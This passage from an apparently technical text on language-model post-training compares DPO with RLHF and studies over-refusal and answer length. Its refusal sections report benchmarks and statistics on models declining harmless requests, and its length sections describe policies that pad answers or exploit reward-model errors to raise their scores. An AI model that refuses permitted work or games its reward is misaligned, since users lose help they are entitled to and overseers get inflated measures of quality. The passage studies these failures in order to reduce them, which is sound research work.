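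Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest preference loss may therefore pick one trained well past the point where its responses were best. Saving several checkpoints during the first pass through the data and comparing their responses is safer, but takes more evaluation. Stopping early also leaves some pairs unused, which is a reason to shuffle the data so that the first quarter is representative.

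### When DPO does worse than RLHF, and when it does not

Shi and colleagues ask what happens if data is unlimited but the models are too limited to represent the ideal solution. The answer depends on which model falls short:

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
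| No | No | Either |

In the second row, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO uses the same limited network to match the preferences in the data, and the closest match may not earn the highest reward. Fresh samples do not always close this gap. In the third row, the reward model loses information that the policy could have learned directly from the pairs. When the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limitations, RLHF and ordinary DPO give equal results, and DPO with fresh samples can beat both.

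The second row is probably more common than the third for models of equal size, because the policy has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so the probability of that token must reflect how good the likely continuations are. Shi and colleagues derive the target for each unfinished response as

$$q^{*}(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^{*}(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

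where s is the next token after y_t. For the last token, q* is the reward itself. Even if the reward follows a simple rule, this target mixes it with everything the reference model might write next.

The same complication makes DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink as fast as (k log d)/n, while DPO's can shrink no faster than d/n. They cite a measurement in which k is 4.2% to 7.5% of d. For d = 4,096, ignoring unknown constants, that would make the reward model's rate 1.6 to 2.9 times better, so the advantage may be modest. The faster rate also requires a training method that strictly limits how many features the reward model uses. The computationally efficient alternative has a weaker guarantee.

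In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Shi and colleagues found that RLHF performed better when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers. DPO with fresh samples performed better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when there were fewer comparisons. The models are small by current standards, although they point to the same trends in other groups' results with larger models.

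*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when the assumed preference model is wrong by a small amount, γ. DPO's shortfall is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². For γ = 0.08, the paper compares 0.08 with a γ² of about 0.006, though the unknown constants could change that ratio considerably. The result assumes a reward model with enough capacity, and the paper warns that ordinary training noise may matter more when γ is below about 0.02. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also treats the mismatch as a property of DPO itself.

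This dependence on the reward model helps explain why direct comparisons of DPO and PPO disagree. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. Xu and colleagues found PPO better in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming, after tuning details such as the batch size. Shi and colleagues attribute one of DPO's early wins to a weak reward model, which Rafailov and colleagues had built from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs. A comparison of DPO and RLHF is therefore partly a test of the reward model, and its result may not hold for a team with a better or worse one.

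## Teaching a model when to refuse

A model that can refuse requests can make two kinds of error, answering a harmful request or declining a harmless one. Neither error rate means much alone, because a model can avoid the first error entirely by declining every request and the second by answering every request.

Suppose a request x has probability p(x) of being harmful, answering a harmful request costs a, and declining a harmless one costs d. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

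$$p(x)\,a>\big(1-p(x)\big)\,d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(x)>\frac{d}{a+d}$$

If answering a harmful request is 19 times as bad as declining a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%. It will then decline some requests that are 90% likely to be harmless, which is the right decision given the available information. Changing the threshold reduces one error rate but raises the other. To reduce both, the model has to get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

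Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so a small rate of over-refusal affects many people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model declines 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It then declines 95 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so 84% of its refusals are mistakes.

### Measuring both errors

A random sample of real requests contains few that a model wrongly refuses, so researchers test for this mistake by writing harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some contain words with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others apply violent words to a harmless target ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"). It also has 200 harmful prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, for example from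 "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

The researchers read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones, which combine a refusal with some help. These were the results for models from 2023 (per cent of prompts, with partial refusals in brackets):

| Model | Harmless prompts declined | Harmful prompts declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38 (21.6) | 99.5 (0.5) |
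| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14 (15.6) | 97.5 (2.5) |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 (0.8) | 23.5 (12.5) |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 (9.2) | 87.5 (9) |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 (2) | 97.5 (2) |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Removing the system prompt from Llama 2 cut its rate of full refusals on harmless prompts by 24 percentage points without retraining, so developers should rule out the system prompt before blaming a training stage. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 declined as many harmful prompts as GPT-4 but more than twice as many harmless ones, so GPT-4 was better at telling them apart.

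XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts properly. They built a larger test automatically. A lightly restricted model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each as five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. The finished test has 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. Its hard subset consists of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models declined.

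Because of this selection, the refusal rate on the hard subset does not measure how often users encounter over-refusal. The selection may also concentrate labelling errors. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote would be harmful. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the hard subset contains, although they put the true share of harmful rewrites below 10%. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so any that passed the vote would tend to end up in the hard subset, where a correct refusal counts as a mistake.

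Across 32 models, up to the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, models that declined more harmful prompts also tended to decline more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. We would expect this pattern if developers had mostly chosen different thresholds for refusal. The correlation does not show that every gain in safety requires more over-refusal, and newer models generally over-refused less than their predecessors.

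Counting refusals is another source of error. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On the harmless XSTest prompts, this search found refusals in 48.4% of Llama 2's responses, while hand labelling found full or partial refusals in 59.6%. For GPT-4, the search found too many, 13.2% compared with 8.4% by hand. One false alarm was a response that began by expressing sympathy to a user who had asked about disposing of a dead hamster.

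Partial refusals are especially easy to miscount. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, found that post-training led image-reading models to combine refusal language with an attempted answer. A phrase search could miscount such responses whether the question was unsafe or, as in this study, unanswerable from the image.

### How SFT ties refusals to surface features

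In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) rewrote as instructions 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful responses. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples.

With 500 to 1,000 safety examples in its training data, the model gave far fewer harmful responses. With 2,000, it was also too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

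The wording of the refusals helps explain the result, because many open with a stock phrase such as "As an AI language model". After a few tokens of a familiar refusal, the rest is easy to predict and adds little to the loss. Training therefore mainly adjusts the probability of the opening words, based on whatever features of the prompt predict them.

Suppose 100 training prompts contain the word "kill", and 99 of them are paired with refusals. A model that used only that word would reach its lowest loss by refusing 99% of such prompts, including "How can I kill weeds?" Using the rest of the prompt would correct its prediction for only one of the 100 examples.

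Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting and consider it the likely cause of their results. Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in which the context made a dangerous phrase safe, such as a question about building a weapon in Minecraft. In most of these responses, the model mentioned the safe context but still refused. The researchers could not confirm this explanation because Meta had not published the training data.

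Refusals can also depend on grammar. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions obeyed harmful instructions more often. Superficial learning can therefore make a model decline harmless prompts that share features with the training examples and answer harmful ones that lack them.

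If every training example is a refusal, the model with the lowest loss refuses everything. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested this on five models that can write Arabic, using 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. ALLaM-7B declined 19% of the harmless prompts before training, 30% after five training steps, and 99.9% after ten steps, or 320 examples.

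Qwen2.5-7B changed more slowly. After ten steps it declined 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones, almost the same rates as with the best mixture of refusals and helpful answers the team found for it (92.4% and 18.6%). Twenty steps later, it declined 85% of harmless prompts. For this model, the helpful examples seem to have prevented this jump in over-refusal without making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. ALLaM and Fanar-1-9B gained more from the helpful examples. Their best mixtures lowered over-refusal and raised refusals of harmful prompts compared with the starting models.

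The best mixture also differed between models. With 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals, ALLaM still declined 92.4% of harmful prompts, but Fanar declined only 79.0%. Among the configurations tested, raising the minimum refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points, and no version of Fanar met the stricter target.

### Reward models that favour caution

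In RLHF, over-refusal can begin with the prompts chosen for the comparisons. If all the prompts are harmful requests, raters will usually prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, so the reward model can fit their choices by giving every refusal a higher score. The data doesn't show that a refusal is a poor response to a harmless question, such as one about weeds.

Policy training then amplifies the mistake. Suppose a model declines a harmless request 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the refusal half a point above a good answer. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of refusing by

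$$\exp(0.5/0.1)=e^{5}\approx148$$

which raises the refusal rate from 1% to 60%.

Bianchi and colleagues found this kind of scoring error in a model they had built to measure harm. They trained it on human ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful responses. It rated answers to ordinary instructions, and to harmless questions about physical safety, as harmful. They attributed this to the training data, which contained only provocative questions. After they added 2,000 helpful exchanges labelled as harmless, the model gave both kinds of answer low harm scores. Nobody trained a policy against the faulty version, so the experiment shows the scoring error but not the over-refusal it would cause.

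A developer can check for the same fault before policy training begins. The developer collects a few hundred harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and has the reward model score a good answer and a polite refusal to each. If the refusal often scores higher, the policy is likely to learn to refuse such prompts.

### Preference pairs can move the threshold either way

DPO's effect on refusals depends partly on which responses are paired. Training on a pair that ranks a refusal above a harmful answer makes refusing relatively more likely on that prompt and, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, probably on similar ones. Ranking an answer above a refusal has the opposite effect. If both responses are helpful answers, the loss contains no term for the probability of refusing, which can rise or fall as a side effect.

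Zbib and colleagues tried both kinds of harmless pair. They started from the SFT models and used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. The harmful pairs always preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless prompts declined and the second the percentage of harmful ones:

| Model | After SFT | DPO, harmless pairs of two helpful answers | DPO, harmless pairs of an answer over a refusal |
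|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |

When trained on pairs that preferred an answer to a refusal, three models declined fewer prompts of both kinds, while Llama declined more of both. These changes look mostly like shifts in the threshold for refusing. The type of harmless pair changed over-refusal by at most three points.

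These pairs may have helped so little because their harmless prompts came from a general collection of Arabic preference data and were not written to resemble harmful requests. Learning to answer obviously harmless prompts may not help a model much with ambiguous ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well-chosen borderline pairs would affect refusals.

In one Llama DPO run, which used pairs of two helpful answers and a training file that listed the harmful pairs first, over-refusal rose to 74.8% and refusals of harmful prompts fell to 89.3%, so the model got worse on both measures. The corresponding run with the harmless pairs first gave 29.5% and 94.9%. The file order may not have caused the difference, because the software reshuffled the data by default and Zbib and colleagues ran each version only once. They treat the result as a sign of fragility. Repeats of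 their selected SFT configurations had varied by less than 0.6 points in over-refusal, so DPO runs may be less repeatable.

The refusal rates are also less certain than the sample size suggests. In an audit of 300 responses, the automatic judge found refusals on 16.7% of the harmless prompts, whereas human annotators found them on 23.3%.

DPO can also weaken appropriate refusals, either through the displacement Razin and colleagues observed or because general preference data contains too few safety examples to maintain them.

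### SFT, reasoning and ORPO compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse in three ways. One version used ordinary SFT. Another used SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe. The third used ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with preference pairs. In this table, the first number is the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts declined. The second is the percentage of harmful requests answered on StrongREJECT, a test that includes requests disguised by role play or encoding:

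| Base model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 / 65.5 | 59.6 / 34.3 | 42.8 / 6.7 | 34.4 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 / 72.1 | 36.0 / 31.0 | 0.8 / 7.9 | 31.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 / 33.3 | 62.4 / 7.4 | 24.0 / 4.3 | 32.0 / 3.8 |

For every model, ordinary SFT had the highest rates of both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A strict refusal threshold cannot explain this, because it would have reduced the number of harmful requests answered. The SFT models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as we would expect if they had learned to refuse based on surface features.

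Reasoning may help because the model has to write down what the request is for before it decides. The differences between the three models fit this explanation. Compared with SFT, over-refusal fell by 35 and 38 points in the Gemma and Qwen versions, which consistently wrote out their reasoning, and by 17 points in the Llama version, which often skipped it. Three models are too few to establish the explanation. Written reasoning can also be wrong, as in one example where the Llama version reasoned that a request for misinformation was safe and then complied.

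The comparison between reasoning and ORPO is less clear. The 95% confidence intervals for over-refusal overlap on Llama and Qwen, so reasoning has a clear advantage only on Gemma. The intervals for SFT and ORPO on Gemma also overlap. Small differences need particular caution because 18 responses changed from refusal to compliance when Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice on another set of 256 harmless prompts.

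We can infer little about DPO from this experiment, because DPO has a different loss and usually starts from an SFT checkpoint instead of a base model. The training data also differed between SFT and ORPO, although Nguyen and colleagues say they held it fixed. The SFT set had 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. The ORPO set had 11,179 prompts, which the team obtained by matching the safety prompts to the larger dataset they came from, and they mention no ordinary instructions in it. ORPO's lower over-refusal may therefore be due to different examples as well as a different loss.

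The researchers counted refusals by searching for a fixed list of phrases. This may have favoured the models that reason, because they may refuse in more varied language that the list would miss. The researchers also used a classifier that flags harmful content, but it cannot show whether the search missed refusals, because a polite refusal contains nothing harmful. A person would need to read the 250 responses from each model to find out.

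### Reducing over-refusal

The most direct remedy is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their safety data had too few such examples, and Röttger and colleagues suggested training on contrasting prompts. Neither group trained a model to test this. In the earlier example, 99 prompts containing "kill" had refusals and one had an answer. Adding 98 harmless prompts containing "kill", each with an answer, would make refusals and answers equally common, so the word alone would no longer predict a refusal and the model would have to use the rest of the sentence.

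The same prompts can be used for every method. SFT needs a good answer to each prompt, while a reward model or DPO needs pairs in which a good answer is preferred to a refusal. The procedure behind OR-Bench could generate many such prompts, though a model trained on them would have to be tested on a different benchmark. Developers also have to decide which borderline requests the model should answer. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a model that accepts any request set in a video game or a novel is easy to trick, so some over-refusal may be worth tolerating.

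RLHF developers can also correct the reward itself. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, have a language model check simple statements about each response, such as whether it refuses or whether it judges the user. The total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,f_i(x,y)$$

where f_i measures how well statement i describes the response and w_i is its weight. The desired behaviour depends on the category of request, so a refusal can earn reward on a harmful prompt and lose it on a harmless one. In the example above, where a refusal scored half a point too high, a one-point penalty would put it half a point below the answer. The best policy would then refuse less than 0.01% of the time instead of 60%. The remedy depends on putting each request in the right category. If the system mistakes a harmless request for a harmful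 one, the rules will reward the unwanted refusal.

Some requests have no right category. A question about the energy needed to ignite fireworks could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb, and the wording may be identical. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) address such cases in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes an approach the company used for GPT-5. Training judges the safety of the response instead of deciding whether to accept the request. The reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety:

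$$r(x,y)=\text{helpfulness}(x,y)\times\text{safety}(x,y)$$

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions that would help a bomb-maker might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General safety advice that refers the user to the manufacturer's instructions might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. The scores still come from a learned judge, and the policy can exploit its errors, as with any reward model.

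Safe completions also make refusal rates less informative. A response that gives general advice but withholds the dangerous details falls between full refusal and full compliance, and a phrase search could classify it as either. To evaluate a model trained this way, developers need to measure how helpful each response is and how serious any harmful content is.

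## Keeping answers from growing too long

Answers can get longer at any stage of post-training, for different reasons. SFT trains a model to copy the length of its examples. A reward model can learn that longer answers are usually preferred. DPO adds up its implicit reward over the tokens of a response. In RLVR, the GRPO algorithm penalises each token of a wrong answer less as the answer gets longer. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about the others. Extra length can also be an improvement, so developers first need a way to tell useful detail from padding.

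### Telling useful length from padding

Win rates from automatic judges depend heavily on length. On AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's response. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding one sentence about style to the prompt. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal responses was 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be better, but a score that changes by 41 points with one instruction is a poor guide to which of two models is better.

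The simplest correction is to compare only responses of similar length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores within each group. This works only where both models have responses in the same group, and in two of their three settings, response lengths before and after standard RLHF hardly overlapped. Another option is to average two win rates, one for prompts where the model's response is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. If the model nearly always writes more, the second rate depends on only a few prompts.

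Dubois and colleagues use all the comparisons and estimate the effect of length with a regression. They model the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's response as

$$\sigma\Big(a+\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_{\text{model}}-\ell_{\text{baseline}}}{s}\Big)+c\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here, a is the general difference between the two models, ℓ is the length of a response and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term allows for how difficult instruction x is for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 extra tokens to 600 matters less than going from none to 100. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the regression gives the length-controlled win rate. If the length term were 0.6 and the other terms cancelled out, the raw win rate would be 65% and the length-controlled one 50%.

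With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The win rate of an early version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places on the leaderboard. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance.

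Length control can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, keeping intact those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to the short length of the cut responses, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced this to 12.2%. When the score was instead an average of two win rates, the same truncation raised it by 40.8 points.

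A more basic limitation is that the regression does not show why a longer response won. If a recipe wins because it includes the oven temperature, length control may also remove some of the credit for that detail. A direct test is to have an editor shorten a sample of responses without removing information and have raters compare the two versions. If they like the short version at least as much, the removed text was padding. This test is too slow for a leaderboard, but a few dozen responses may be enough to interpret a change in the average.

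Dubois and colleagues tested their correction only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, so the size of the correction must be re-estimated for other judges and tasks. The underlying length bias persisted after GPT-4 Turbo, and in 2025 Ettinger and colleagues still had to limit length differences in some of the preference data for Olmo 3.

### SFT and the length of its examples

SFT teaches a model to copy the length of its training responses, along with their other features, because the model also learns to predict the special token that ends a response. If half the responses to a prompt have 100 tokens and half have 400, the model with the lowest loss writes each length half the time.

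This assumes that the loss adds up all the tokens with equal weight. If the software divides each example's loss by its length, the best distribution becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. In the same example, the model would then write the short response 80% of the time. An apparently minor choice in the code can therefore change the length of the answers even though the data stays the same.

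The remedy is to use shorter examples, but only for prompts that need short answers. SFT can teach a model different answer lengths for different prompts. Answers from one SFT checkpoint that Singhal and colleagues used averaged 100 tokens on general questions and 59 in conversations. Cutting every example to the same length would remove this variation and train the model to leave out explanations that some users need. Developers can check for missing explanations by using questions that require several steps to compare checkpoints trained on the original and the shortened examples.

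### Reward models that learn to score length

Singhal and colleagues studied length in RLHF with LLaMA 7B models and three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by their upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote the rejected responses after instructions such as to be unhelpful. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and then trained a policy with PPO:

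| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The longer response won only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models' scores depended strongly on length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the scores during training. On most pairs, the models never became confident about which response was better. When they were confident, they usually scored the longer response higher, even when that was wrong. Length seems to have been one of the few features the models could learn easily from this data.

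The last row comes from comparing responses of similar length, grouped into 20-token ranges. On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer responses rather than better scores at a given length. Better scores accounted for a larger share on Stack, perhaps partly because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

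$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

The length-only reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A simulated panel of judges, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting policies with the SFT models. The length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the policies trained on learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. Equal models would each win 50%, so the length-only reward reproduced three-quarters of the RLHF gain on WebGPT and slightly more than all of it on Stack and RLCD.

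The judges may well have favoured length, but training for length must have done more than teach the models to pad their answers. As a control, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The pattern on RLCD was similar. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the responses were longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

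To correct the reward model, developers can balance its training pairs so that the longer response wins as often as the shorter one. This removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack, but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy on test pairs dropped by seven to nine points on all three datasets, leaving it barely better than guessing on WebGPT, at 52.6%.

That drop in accuracy exaggerates the loss of quality, because the preferred responses in the test pairs also tend to be longer. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judges preferred it to the standard RLHF policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing reduced the average from 94 tokens to 82, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

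Adding pairs that contrast a relevant response with a response to a different prompt also lowered the correlation with length, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. The resulting policies did about as well as standard RLHF on WebGPT, better on Stack and worse on RLCD. On Stack, though, the answers were no shorter.

Changes to policy training were less successful. Tripling the KL penalty nearly halved the length on WebGPT but barely changed it on the other two datasets, and the policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with standard RLHF. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward prevented training from improving the reward at all on WebGPT and Stack. It is therefore better to measure the length bias before policy training starts, which developers can do by sampling eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts and calculating the correlation between score and length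 within each set.

### How length can earn implicit reward in DPO

DPO's implicit reward also depends on length, because it is a sum over the tokens of the response:

$$\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training raises the natural log-probability of every token by 0.02, which makes each token about 2% more probable. With β = 0.1, a 100-token response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2, and a 400-token response has one of 0.8. If the longer response is the chosen one, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.44 purely because that response is longer.

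If the shorter response is the chosen one, the same change raises the loss to 1.04. The sum therefore makes length matter, but the data determines whether training favours long or short responses. The effect of length also reverses when tokens become less probable, as they often do under likelihood displacement, because a longer response then loses more reward.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences, one for conversations and one for summaries. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens rather than 75.7 in conversations and 37.9 rather than 35.2 in summaries. After DPO, the models' responses were about twice as long as both the chosen and the rejected ones. Smaller values of β gave longer responses.

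Park and colleagues then checked how the implicit reward varied with length. The two had little or no correlation on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on responses that the trained policies wrote. The researchers conclude that DPO exploits errors on unfamiliar responses, as happens when a policy over-optimises a reward model. They did not test whether summing the reward over tokens was a separate cause. Summing can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform gain per token would also have produced a correlation on the dataset's responses.

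Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward before deriving the DPO loss, which becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big]+\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

This makes the model learn more from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. With α = 0.01, the weighting factor in the gradient starts at 0.40 if the chosen response is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one and at 0.60 if it is 40 tokens shorter, instead of at 0.5 in both cases.

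The penalty made responses much shorter. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates rose slightly for conversations and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to rate longer responses higher, so its scores for the shorter ones may have been too low. In a longer run on conversations, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of responses within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. The penalised model kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and responses almost half as long. This suggests that some early peaks in DPO occur because the model quickly learns to write longer responses, although the experiment covers only one small model.

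*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss counts the likelihood of long responses. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance.

### Averaging over tokens

SimPO replaces the sum with an average. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the loss for a pair as

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

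where γ is the margin by which the chosen response should win. With β = 2, a response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 scores −1, whether it has 100 tokens or 400. Extra tokens still help if they are easier to predict than the rest, because they raise the average, so the change does not remove every incentive to pad.

When Meng and colleagues took the average out of SimPO, the length-controlled win rate on Mistral 7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. They also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability, which was 0.82 for SimPO without the average, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

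Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so these numbers are not evidence that switching from DPO to SimPO shortens answers. DPO divides by the reference model's probabilities, which offsets part of the effect of length, while SimPO has no reference model and needs the average to compensate. DPO also does not always lengthen answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods made answers slightly shorter, perhaps because the training pairs came from the model's own responses.

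In that experiment, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 44.7%, compared with 40.3% for DPO, so averaging did not visibly reduce chat quality. Dropping the reference model is risky, however. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning, but acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

A comparison of SimPO with CPO shows why a preference method needs a length-controlled test. Neither method uses a reference model, but models trained with CPO wrote responses about 50% longer on average. With Mistral-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO 22.6% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which made no correction for length, but lost 23.8% to 32.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

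### Long wrong answers in GRPO

In RLVR, answers can grow even though the checker ignores length. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token of response i the same advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO calculates each response's advantage relative to R, the rewards of the whole group, so correct responses have positive advantages and wrong ones have negative advantages. The original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens in the response. A penalty of 1 is therefore 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but 0.001 per token for one of 1,000 tokens. Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token of the short one.

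Each token of a correct answer gets more credit when the answer is short, so the bias should shorten right answers and lengthen wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same effect and reports that a fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong responses than when trained only on right ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined whether this bias could explain why answers grow longer during reinforcement learning on maths. Many researchers had taken the longer answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model once with GRPO and once with a modified version, Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO.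 On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO performed about as well as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

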